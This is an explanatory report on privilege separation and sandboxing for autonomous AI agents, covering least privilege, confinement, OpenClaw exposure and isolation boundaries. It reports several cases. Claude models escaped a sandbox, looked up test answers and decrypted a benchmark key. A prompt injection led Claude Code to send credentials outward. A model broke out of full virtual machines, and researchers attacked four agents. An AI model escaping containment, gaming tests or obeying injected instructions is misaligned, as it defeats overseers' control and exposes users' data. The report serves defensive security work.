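# Privilege and isolation requirements for deploying autonomous AI agents in production

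## What an agent with host access can do, and what privilege and isolation mean

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Some tools do one narrow thing, such as looking up a calendar entry. Others give the agent host access, which means it can run commands and read or write files on the machine where it runs. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have host access because they need to run the software they write to find out whether it works. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer group of agents, modelled on the open-source OpenClaw, that can use shell commands and local files as well as a person's email, calendar and other accounts.

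Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which the company's engineers would have refused to grant a year earlier. Organisations therefore have to decide where an agent may run, especially when the same machine holds a sensitive workload, meaning a program or data store whose exposure, alteration or outage would cause serious harm. The decision depends largely on privilege, which is what an account, process or credential may do, and isolation, which is a technical boundary that stops code on one side from reaching resources on the other. Unless someone deliberately restricts its privilege and isolates it, an agent starts out with far more access than its task needs.

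### A coding agent on a company server

Suppose a company keeps a database of its customers' names, addresses and orders on a Linux server. The same server runs the build system, which turns source code into the program that customers install. The server also holds credentials for the company's cloud account, some in a configuration file and some in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. An engineer installs a coding agent to fix bugs and runs it under the account she uses for maintenance. Her account can read the database password, edit the build scripts and use the cloud credentials, because she has needed to do each of these things at some point. The agent can therefore do them too, although nobody decided that it should.

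The company is invented, but the arrangement is plausible. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) takes as a representative case a coding agent with shell access, credentials in its environment variables, a network connection to internal services and write access to shared files. The agent needs the shell to run tests, but companies often don't examine what else it can reach through it.

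### From the model's output to a system command

The engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the login code. Her request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it context and executes the actions it requests. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and her request. The model returns structured text that names a tool, in this case the shell, and supplies its arguments, here a command that runs the test suite.

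At this point nothing has happened on the server. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI likewise says that a model by itself can only propose shell commands. The harness reads the proposed command, passes it to a shell and adds the output to the list of messages. The model then receives the longer list and produces either another request or a final answer. Pirch and colleagues write this loop as an algorithm that stops when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a design in which one shell process stays alive throughout, so the working directory, environment variables and new files carry over between commands.

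A proposed action takes effect when the harness starts a process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls what that process may do, because every program has to go through it to open a file or contact another program. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, each process carries numerical user and group IDs. The kernel checks these when the process tries to open a file or to send another process a signal, which is how one program stops another. A new process receives copies of its parent's IDs. On the company server, the engineer's login session started the harness, which started the shell, which started the test suite, so all of them run with her IDs. The kernel has no field to record that a language model, rather than the engineer, chose the command.

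The command therefore carries all of the account's authority, not just the part a test run needs. The kernel's check would give the same result if the next command read the cloud credentials instead. Child processes also inherit environment variables, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that these include cloud and model-provider keys simply because the harness did not remove them. The harness itself usually has no internal isolation either. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) observes that in agents people install on their own machines, every stage of the software runs with the full privileges of whoever launched it, so nothing contains a fault in one component.

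Many harnesses inspect commands or ask the user before running them, but inspection covers the text of a command, while the harm comes from what the resulting process does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can neither see nor control what happens inside it. Anthropic describes the sample command filter in its documentation as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and names isolation as the real control. It also warns in its security guide for Claude Code that a command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

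Security researchers call this kind of authority ambient because a program has it just by running under a user's account, without presenting permission for each specific action. In 1988 Norman Hardy described the resulting problem, now known as the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged program takes direction from two parties, holds authority from both, and has no way to keep the two apart. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies this to coding agents, where one party is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) more precisely places the split between the harness, which has the user's privileges, and the model, which picks the names of the files and other resources those privileges act on.

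### Why privilege and isolation are different things

Restricting an agent's privileges and isolating it both limit what it can reach, but a deployment can easily do one well and the other poorly, so a strong measure of one does not substitute for the other.

Suppose the company moves its agent into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and copies in the cloud credentials so that the agent can deploy its fixes. The virtual machine is a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, network and system functions that code inside it can reach. Sandboxes range from restrictions on a single process to separate machines. Even if this one works as intended, the agent could delete the company's cloud storage with one valid request, because the cloud provider would accept the credentials. A shipped product had a milder version of this problem. An earlier edition of Anthropic's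 *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* noted that the sandbox's default settings limited where a command could write but still let it read the usual files for cloud credentials and for keys to other machines.

Now suppose the company instead gives the agent a fresh account with almost no permissions and runs it in a container on the original server. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network that still uses the host's kernel. The agent has no database password and cannot open the database's files, but the database relies on the same kernel. A flaw in that kernel could give code in the container control of the whole machine, including the customer records, and a review of the agent's permissions would not reveal this risk. This is why NVIDIA recommends virtualisation that separates the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

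Pirch and colleagues found both kinds of weakness in the four agents they examined: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four fed trusted and untrusted data into a single model context, which is a failure of isolation. They also enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, which is a failure to separate privileges. The paper likens the model to an untrusted user and the harness to a kernel. The comparison is useful, but it overstates how well the harness is protected. The processor helps keep ordinary programs out of an operating system kernel's memory, whereas a typical harness is itself an ordinary program, running under the same account as the commands it is supposed to restrict.

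### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. In their terms, a principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and is therefore the unit of accountability. A domain is the set of objects that a principal can currently reach directly. The problem with the arrangement on the company server is that the engineer and her agent are one principal with one domain.

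Their paper also sets out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Levchenko (2017) still taught it from the original paper in *Principles*, a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually stops the program from working, so someone notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things allows access that normal use may never reveal. The engineer's agent has the unsafe default, because it can access everything her account can reach until somebody removes that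 access.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because it requires knowing in advance what the job needs. A payroll program's developer can list its files beforehand, but an agent's model decides what it needs as it works. To fix a test, the agent may need a new software package, a different directory or a look at the database's structure. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that overly tight permissions can stop agents from finishing tasks that call for different tools in different contexts. *Authority Is Not a String* proposes having a separate model call predict the necessary files and commands from only the user's request and the project's file tree, before the agent reads anything an outsider might have written. Outside text therefore cannot widen the prediction, though the prediction may still be too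 narrow or too broad.

Even perfectly applied, least privilege does not stop a program from passing on confidential data that it needs to do its work. Lampson (1973) had already raised this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, with the example of a customer who runs someone else's program on his own data. Access control does not help the customer, because he has granted the access himself. If the program computes the wrong answer, he has the answer as evidence, but if it leaks his data, there will generally be no sign of it.

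Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use:

- Storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and its owner later reads.
- Legitimate channels, which exist to carry some information out of the program. His example was the bill for the service, into which a program could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. A program might vary how heavily it loads the machine, for instance, while another program watches the machine's performance and decodes the pattern.

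In "A Note on the Confinement Problem", Lampson stated a rule that would be enough to prevent leakage: a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His weaker rule was that any program a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer. The customer can dictate what goes into the channels that remain. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information can pass.

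The coding agent faces this problem when it has to reproduce a bug that occurs only with one customer's order. Least privilege permits the agent to read the order because the job requires it. Confinement governs whether the order can then leave the server, in a network request or in the text of a bug report. Agents are also harder to confine than the programs Lampson considered. He assumed that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, whereas Anthropic reports that a growing share of what its agents work with persists between sessions. And a coding agent usually needs to communicate with a code repository, a source of software packages and the company that hosts its model, so realistic confinement leaves some channels open and tries to restrict what can pass through them.

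### Three sources of harm and the blast radius

Anthropic divides the risks to its agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. The engineer might misuse the agent without malice, by telling it to get around a check that annoys her or by approving a destructive command she does not understand.

Model misbehaviour means harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were running on and decrypt its answer key. In these cases the models seem to have pursued the assigned goal too zealously, and better models may not solve the problem. According to Anthropic, weaker models are more likely to misread a situation, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought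 to write down.

An outside attacker can attack the harness with conventional methods or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. On the company server, a bug report from a supposed customer could contain such instructions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* stresses that this kind of harm doesn't require a software vulnerability and can occur even when every tool works exactly as its designers intended.

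The categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work from a colleague. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences failed because they rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Whether the cause was a careless user or an outside attacker makes no difference to protecting the credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented this, namely a block on the outgoing connection and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

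That conclusion generalises because such limits apply regardless of why an action is attempted. The kernel decides whether a process may open a file by checking the process's IDs and the file's permissions, whatever the motive for the request. If a credential is not in the sandbox, nothing in the sandbox can leak it, whether the attempt originates with a user, a model or an attacker. Defences aimed at causes have to recognise the cause every time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent session has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a seriously harmful command. Over 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Measured success rates for prompt injection vary considerably between models and tests, but at any rate above zero, the risk grows with repeated attempts in the same way.

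The resulting loss depends on the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach. Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with capability and access. In April 2026, it held back the model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high.

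The blast radius on the company server includes everything the agent's account can affect, directly or indirectly. The agent can expose or destroy the customer records. It can use the cloud credentials to affect machines and data elsewhere. It can also use the build scripts to alter the program that customers install, so the damage may extend to computers the company does not own. This last path is easy to miss because the agent only has to edit a file, which the build system later runs as part of its normal work.

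Limiting what an agent can access does not protect the things it can still access. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage the folder that a user has shared with it, and an agent needs some access to be useful. The limit also applies regardless of who gives the instruction, which is both its strength and its main shortcoming. If the agent's account may read the orders table, the agent can read it whether the request comes from the engineer or from a sentence buried in a bug report. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists as an open problem how to make an agent's authority depend on the source of an instruction as well as on the agent's permissions.

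## Why running an agent in a shared environment is unsafe

A shared environment is a machine, cluster, account or service that the agent uses alongside other people, agents or workloads. The company server is one, because the coding agent runs there next to the customer database and the build system. Anything the agent shares with them can let it affect them, even when its task is unrelated. This can harm confidentiality (someone learns what they should not), integrity (someone alters data or software) or availability (something stops working).

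### What the agent shares with its neighbours

Files holding credentials matter most among those the agent can access through the engineer's account. Reading them compromises confidentiality, and anyone who uses the credentials to change or delete data also compromises integrity and availability. Developers often keep credentials in ordinary files. The DFIR Report's *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) describes a criminal operation that took credentials for cloud, payment and database services from tens of thousands of .env files, the small text files in which developers keep a program's settings. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 12 of 14 attacks aimed at credentials succeeded against QClaw, a variant of the OpenClaw agent. An agent may also look for credentials without any attacker involved.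 A writer at Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, recalls watching a local agent search a machine-wide settings file for credentials it needed to upload a file.

Processes that run under the same account have little protection from each other. The agent's commands can stop the engineer's other programs, and on Linux they can usually read the environment variables those programs started with, which may include passwords. Many local services accept connections only from their own machine and then require little or no proof of identity. If a database is set up this way, the agent could read or change the orders without opening the database's files.

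OpenClaw itself relied on this kind of trust. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, explains that OpenClaw treated connections from its own machine as secure. Some owners ran another program on the same machine that forwarded traffic from the internet, and OpenClaw could not distinguish that traffic from local requests. This could let anyone access an installation without logging in.

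Suppose the company's build system also packages its product in containers using Docker, a common container manager. Programs send requests to Docker's background service through a socket, a special file that serves as a connection point. The service normally runs with full administrator rights, so an agent that can use the socket effectively has administrator control of the server, which puts confidentiality, integrity and availability all at risk. The agent can also use the socket to get around limits placed on its own processes, because the containers it requests start as children of Docker's service rather than of the agent. Pirch and colleagues had to allow for this when they built a monitor for their experiments, since a monitor that follows only the agent's processes misses those containers.

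All the programs on the server share one kernel, which allocates processor time, memory and disk space. If the agent starts a test suite that uses up the memory, the kernel may shut down the database to free some. Customers then cannot place orders, although nobody has attacked anything and the agent has stayed within its permissions. A kernel flaw would put confidentiality and integrity at risk too, even if the agent ran in a container.

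If the server is a rented cloud machine, the company may have assigned permissions to the machine itself, which let programs on it request short-lived credentials from an internal address. By default, any program on the machine can usually make this request, so the agent can obtain the same credentials as the build system, even if the ones in the configuration file are deleted. If the machine can only read one storage folder, the risk is to confidentiality, but if it can create and delete other machines, integrity and availability are at risk across much of what the company runs. Agents often run on rented machines. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, found that 98.6% of 2,500 addresses of internet-reachable installations belonged to cloud or hosting providers.

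Finally, some of the agent's changes outlast the session. It may save notes for later use, edit its own configuration or schedule a task. This mainly threatens integrity, because a later session or another program acts on the altered material. Microsoft warns that a single prompt injection can keep steering an agent if it changes the agent's saved instructions. On the company server, an altered build script would keep affecting the product after the engineer closed the agent. The agent's logs may also be unreliable, since Pirch and colleagues tampered with the logs of three of the four agents they tested.

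### Sharing with people, workloads, customers and other agents

Who else uses the environment affects which of these resources matter most and who bears the harm.

On a workstation, the agent shares the environment with its user. The user's browser is logged in to company services, their email is open, and their keys to other machines are on the disk. Confidentiality is the main concern, though anything the agent sends or deletes is also recorded as the user's work. The user has at least chosen to run the agent and may notice when it does something odd.

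An agent on a server shares the machine with another workload, whose users had no say in the arrangement. Availability matters far more there than on a laptop because an outage affects every customer at once. In March 2026, the security blog CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of machines that also ran an exposed copy of OpenClaw (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). The scan could not show whether those databases held live data or were empty tests.

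A cloud platform may run several customers' agents on the same hardware or in the same service. Customers cannot inspect each other's agents, and an attacker can sign up as a customer to run hostile code. Careful permissions inside one customer's account do not help if the boundary between accounts fails, so every customer depends on the provider's isolation. Octopus Deploy quotes Red Hat's recommendation that such platforms run agents' code in disposable sandboxes and keep credentials outside them.

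When agents share memory or storage, one agent may read and follow what another has written. Microsoft discusses Moltbook, a social network where agents post and read messages, and notes that one malicious post can reach many agents. The harm to integrity spreads without anyone breaking into a second machine. Shared storage is also vulnerable to ordinary configuration errors. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), Moltbook's operators misconfigured its database, which exposed the keys and private messages of more than 32,000 registered agents. Agents can also communicate through a service that wasn't meant for messages, such as a shared store of software packages.

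### Microsoft's guidance on OpenClaw

OpenClaw can involve all four kinds of sharing, depending on where its owner installs it and what it connects to. In guidance for companies published in February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials".

OpenClaw can run untrusted code because it can download skills, add-ons that may include programs, from a public registry where malware has appeared. It also takes in untrusted instructions when it reads web pages and messages that strangers wrote. It has persistent credentials because it stores access tokens for email, code repositories and other services so that it can keep working unattended. An attacker who influences the agent through a skill or a message therefore acts with valid credentials. This activity often looks like legitimate automation, so the company may not notice it.

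For these reasons, Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard personal or company workstation. Such a machine holds its user's accounts, documents and developer credentials, and the agent inherits the trust placed in the machine and in every identity it can use there. Microsoft assumes that an agent able to browse the web and install extensions will eventually process malicious input, so it prioritizes containing the damage and recovering from it.

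Microsoft suggests that most organisations may do best not to deploy OpenClaw at all. For those with a legitimate need to evaluate it, the guidance sets a minimum:

- The agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work.
- It has accounts and tokens created only for it, with low privileges, and works only on non-sensitive data.
- Staff regularly check its saved instructions for rules or trusted sources that nobody meant to add.
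- They reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it immediately if it behaves strangely.

Microsoft also recommends limiting outgoing connections to the destinations the work requires. A backup of OpenClaw's working folder preserves its state without the credentials, while a backup of its whole directory includes them. Either backup may also contain malicious instructions, so restoring one helps only if it predates the compromise.

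The company server would fail this standard on every important point. It is in daily use, the agent has the engineer's credentials, and the data is sensitive.

Microsoft bases its case mostly on how the software works. The attack it describes step by step is a plausible scenario, not an incident its researchers investigated. Microsoft also sells many of the monitoring products it recommends, but its central advice, to use a separate machine, separate credentials and harmless data, does not depend on them.

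### How many installations are exposed

*ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's security model assumes a trusted local machine, but many people run it on networks and with several users. Scanning companies can measure part of how people run OpenClaw by counting the web-based control panels they can reach from the internet. Researchers disagree about how these panels came to be exposed. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the panel accepts only local connections by default, while Techzine, citing findings by the security company SecurityScorecard, reports that the default is to accept connections from any network.

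Several groups counted exposed installations in early 2026. Cruz scanned the internet daily and added up the distinct installations. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the number from the company's first 24 hours of scanning. CyberDesserts queried Censys's scanning data, and Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports a later count by Censys.

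| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Source | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Panels identified by page title |
| January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 | Cruz | Distinct installations over the period, default port only |
| February | More than 40,000 | SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of scanning |
| March 31 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Four of OpenClaw's own ports |
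| April 7 | 85,478 | Help Net Security | Control panels found by Censys |

The counts in the table used different methods, so they do not show a single trend. CyberDesserts compared its own figure with the 135,000 that SecurityScorecard had reported in February and concluded that exposure had fallen by about half. That comparison seems weak because the CyberDesserts query covered only OpenClaw's own ports, whereas *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* had found just 47.3% of installations on OpenClaw's main port and most of the rest on ordinary web ports. A week after the CyberDesserts count, Censys counted 85,478. *ASTELD* repeats a figure of about 500,000 for late March. It is safest to conclude that at least tens of thousands of installations were reachable during the spring.

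Censys noted that most of the exposed panels it found still required a token, although Cruz showed that OpenClaw would accept a token of one character. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good*, covering the company's research, gave about 63%, so the true share is uncertain. An intruder gets whatever access the agent has. Cruz traced some of the installations to organisations in healthcare, finance and government.

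These scans cannot find an agent behind a firewall. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes the port is no longer counted but may still be running OpenClaw beside a production database.

Other evidence comes from reported flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15. Many concerned the gateway, the component that connects the others, and an attacker who controls it can reach all of them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified 521 weaknesses from 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues. Access problems, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, unwanted exposure 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. People report only what they notice, so the true shares may differ, but these suggest that excessive access is a problem in practice.

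### What four agents lacked

The scans count the agents that strangers can reach, but they don't measure how well an agent separates the people and tools that use it legitimately. Pirch and colleagues tested this separation in their May 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems. They chose the most popular GitHub project of each of four types: OpenClaw for its broad functions, IronClaw for its focus on security, Nanobot for its small codebase, and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

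The researchers checked each agent for nine protections that operating systems commonly have. They then ran 16 attacks, using an open-weight Qwen model and, where possible, recommended settings. They reset a virtual machine to a clean state before each test and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. A monitor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

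Each of the four agents put everything into a single model context, so none had the process isolation that would limit each tool to the data it needs and keep users' sessions separate. Only NemoClaw sandboxed the whole agent and comprehensively filtered its network traffic. None fully protected its logs against tampering.

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw. Seven of the 12 attacks that applied to IronClaw succeeded, as did seven of the 15 that applied to Nanobot. Sandboxing helped considerably. Nanobot blocked all five attacks that tested sandboxing, and NemoClaw and IronClaw each blocked four.

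NemoClaw's sandbox protected credentials on the host, but all five attacks on the separation between users and between tools still worked. A boundary around the whole agent does not separate the users who share that agent. In all four agents, one user could obtain data that another had entrusted to the agent.

Pirch and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. When they repeated the attacks with the more capable GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 still worked on OpenClaw, including one that read another user's data. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked. They did not rework most of the failed attacks, partly to save money, so a determined attacker might do better. A stronger model therefore seems to reduce the risk without supplying the missing boundary.

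It is less clear how far the findings extend to other agents. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents because they consider those agents' environments more tightly controlled. But *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls OpenClaw highly representative, since proprietary agents often borrow from or build on such open-source projects. The findings on files and credentials are relevant to the company server because the engineer runs her agent without a sandbox. The leaks between users would matter only if colleagues began to share the agent.

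### Whether a narrow, managed agent needs a sandbox

All of these agents can run commands. Many companies instead want a centrally managed agent that can do only a few things, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, through tools the company has written. Octopus Deploy argues that "sandbox" has little meaning for agents like this because a model can act only through its tools, so companies need to secure the tools. These are typical web services, which companies already have policies and practices for securing.

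This is largely right, because an agent without a shell cannot read the server's files, stop other processes, use Docker's socket or request the machine's credentials unless one of its tools allows it. Suppose the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, checks both and refuses anything above a fixed limit. A manipulated model could request improper refunds up to that limit, but it could not take over the server. Microsoft similarly says that security on a managed platform centres on identities, connections to other services and data boundaries, while a company that hosts an agent itself must also protect the machine, the add-ons and the saved state.

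The argument no longer holds when a tool runs code the model has written, because that tool is in effect a shell. Octopus Deploy's own examples include OpenAI's recommendation to use a sandbox when an agent needs to run commands or manipulate files. A tool may also do more than its name suggests. If a "run report" tool accepts any database query, the agent can read every table that the tool's account can read.

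Even where no tool runs code, the argument assumes that companies secure these services as well as they know how to. Many systems reachable from the internet are poorly secured. Help Net Security reports that Censys studied servers running n8n, an automation program that companies now use to connect agents to other services. Of the servers that disclosed their version, 76.1% ran a release with at least one critical vulnerability, and these servers store credentials for the services they connect. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) describes servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and that let anyone connect without credentials. Exposed servers are probably worse run than internal ones, so these figures show that the assumption can fail but don't measure how often it does.

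A web service normally checks who is calling, but here the caller is the agent. If the agent uses one account for all customers, even a well-run order service cannot identify the customer behind a request. The company can fix this by passing the customer's identity with each call and making the service check it. It also has to keep each customer's conversation out of other customers' sessions, a separation that all four agents in the operating-system comparison lacked.

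Tools that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate externally. A customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders and sends replies meets all three conditions, even without shell access. An instruction hidden in an email could lead it to send one customer's address to someone else, even though each tool call would be permitted. A sandbox would not prevent this, since sending email is part of the agent's job. The company would have to limit what the email tool can do, for example by letting it send order details only to the email address on that order.

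## Isolating the agent's code from the host

An agent that can run commands needs a boundary between its processes and the rest of the machine, and the engineer's agent on the company server has none. The available boundaries differ mainly in how much software the agent's code shares with what it should not reach. This matters because a flaw in the shared software can let the agent's code past the boundary.

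### Seven boundaries, from a user account to a separate machine

Suppose a command from the agent tries to read the file that holds the company's database password. What happens next depends on the boundary.

The weakest form of isolation is a separate user account for the agent's code. To open a file that holds a database password, a command must make a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The kernel refuses if only the database's account may read the file. A separate account uses almost no extra time or memory, and ordinary software runs under it unchanged. NVIDIA recommends one where possible. But a single file with careless permissions can expose the password, and so can a flaw in any program that runs with administrator rights on behalf of ordinary users.

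Operating-system sandboxing restricts a process regardless of which account it runs under. macOS has Seatbelt. Linux has Landlock, which restricts file access and some connections, and seccomp, which restricts system calls. Wang and Zheng (2026) used the two Linux mechanisms to build *Sandlock*, a sandbox for agents. The kernel enforces the rules that can be settled in advance, such as which folders are readable. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it contacts. Even under an engineer's own account, the agent's code cannot read a file containing a password unless the rules allow it. In all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, Sandlock permitted or blocked actions as the policy required. However, the agent's code still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let it bypass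 every rule. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from Sandlock's scope and recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

Code in a container can't see the host's password file unless someone mounts it, which means making a host file or folder visible inside the container. System calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is still enough to break the boundary. A shared kernel can also fail without an attack. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs its agents' code. One agent there ran an ordinary text search across the whole file system, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

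A container's isolation also depends heavily on how the operator starts it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates container isolation as "setup dependent". Its hardened example removes administrator capabilities and network access, makes the container's files read-only, limits memory and the number of processes, and runs the agent as an ordinary user.

gVisor, which Google develops, gives a container a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Its main component, the Sentry, receives the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself. When a file does come from the host, a helper process called the Gofer can open it on the Sentry's behalf. The command that looks for the password therefore gets its answer from the Sentry, and the host's kernel receives only a narrow set of requests. An attacker would normally have to exploit the Sentry first and would then still have limited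 access to the host's kernel. A flaw in the part of that kernel which gVisor still uses remains a risk.

A microVM has its own full kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features isolate from the host's. If the agent's command tries to read the host's password file, the request goes to this guest kernel, which cannot find the file. To read a file on the microVM's own disk, the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual disk, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, fetches the data. Firecracker, a monitor Amazon created for its cloud services, leaves out most emulated devices so that the guest has less to attack. Kata Containers puts each container in its own small virtual machine. A flaw in the guest kernel gives the agent control of the guest only, but a single flaw in the monitor, or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, could be enough to break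 the isolation.

Experts disagree about whether this makes microVMs stronger than gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor lower because it relies on the host's operating system. Anthropic rates both "excellent" if the operator sets them up correctly, and warns that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor (the software that runs it) and its emulated devices.

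A full virtual machine handles the file read in the same way as a microVM but emulates more hardware, so it can run a complete desktop or mobile operating system. Emulating that hardware takes more code, which can contain more flaws. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber defeated an ordinary full virtual machine three times, once by crashing the host rather than reaching the target file, but did not escape from Firecracker. The tests used one researcher's machine, and the model might have succeeded against Firecracker with more time. Even so, a well-maintained microVM looks like the safer choice for containing hostile code, and the better reason to choose a full virtual machine is compatibility.

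The strongest boundary is a separate physical machine. It shares no kernel, hypervisor or memory with the company server, so commands the agent runs can search only that machine's disk. The agent can reach a password on the server only over the network, by exploiting a vulnerable service or using a credential that somebody left on the agent's machine. The machine can run any software its hardware supports, but the company pays for a whole computer that may be idle most of the time.

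Whichever boundary a company picks, it must also decide where to run the software that enforces the agent's file and network rules. If that software shares a virtual machine with the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can switch off the rules and alter the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. The agent runs in one, and the other holds the rules, credentials and logs. All the agent's file and network operations pass through the second machine. In a prototype on a small development board, file-system performance fell by less than 15%, while network throughput fell by 51–70%. The design requires changes to the processor's firmware, so it is not yet ready for general use, and it does not detect harmful actions that the rules permit.

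### What the stronger boundaries cost

Start-up time matters because an agent can run dozens of short commands a minute. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed a full container start on one machine, including any virtual machine boot, with the software images already on disk. The paper introduces a competing system, so its comparisons warrant some caution. Wang and Zheng measured their own sandbox on a different computer.

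| Boundary | Start-up time | Source | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Sandlock) | About 6 ms | Wang and Zheng | Running one short command |
| Docker container | 0.57 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Full container start |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Full container start |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Virtual machine and container start |
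| Firecracker | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Virtual machine and container start |

Anthropic gives a much lower startup time for Firecracker, under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. That time covers only the virtual machine's boot and excludes the other steps needed before the container is usable.

On a machine that has not run the software before, the isolation boundary may have little effect on startup time. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. They then tested snapshots, which are copies of a sandbox's memory saved after it has started and loaded its packages. Loading one package from disk took 2.74–7.28 seconds, or 1.00–2.80 seconds if it was already compiled, while restoring a snapshot took 0.29–0.42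 seconds. Across 50 snapshots, the restore time was about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot would take roughly 0.63 seconds.

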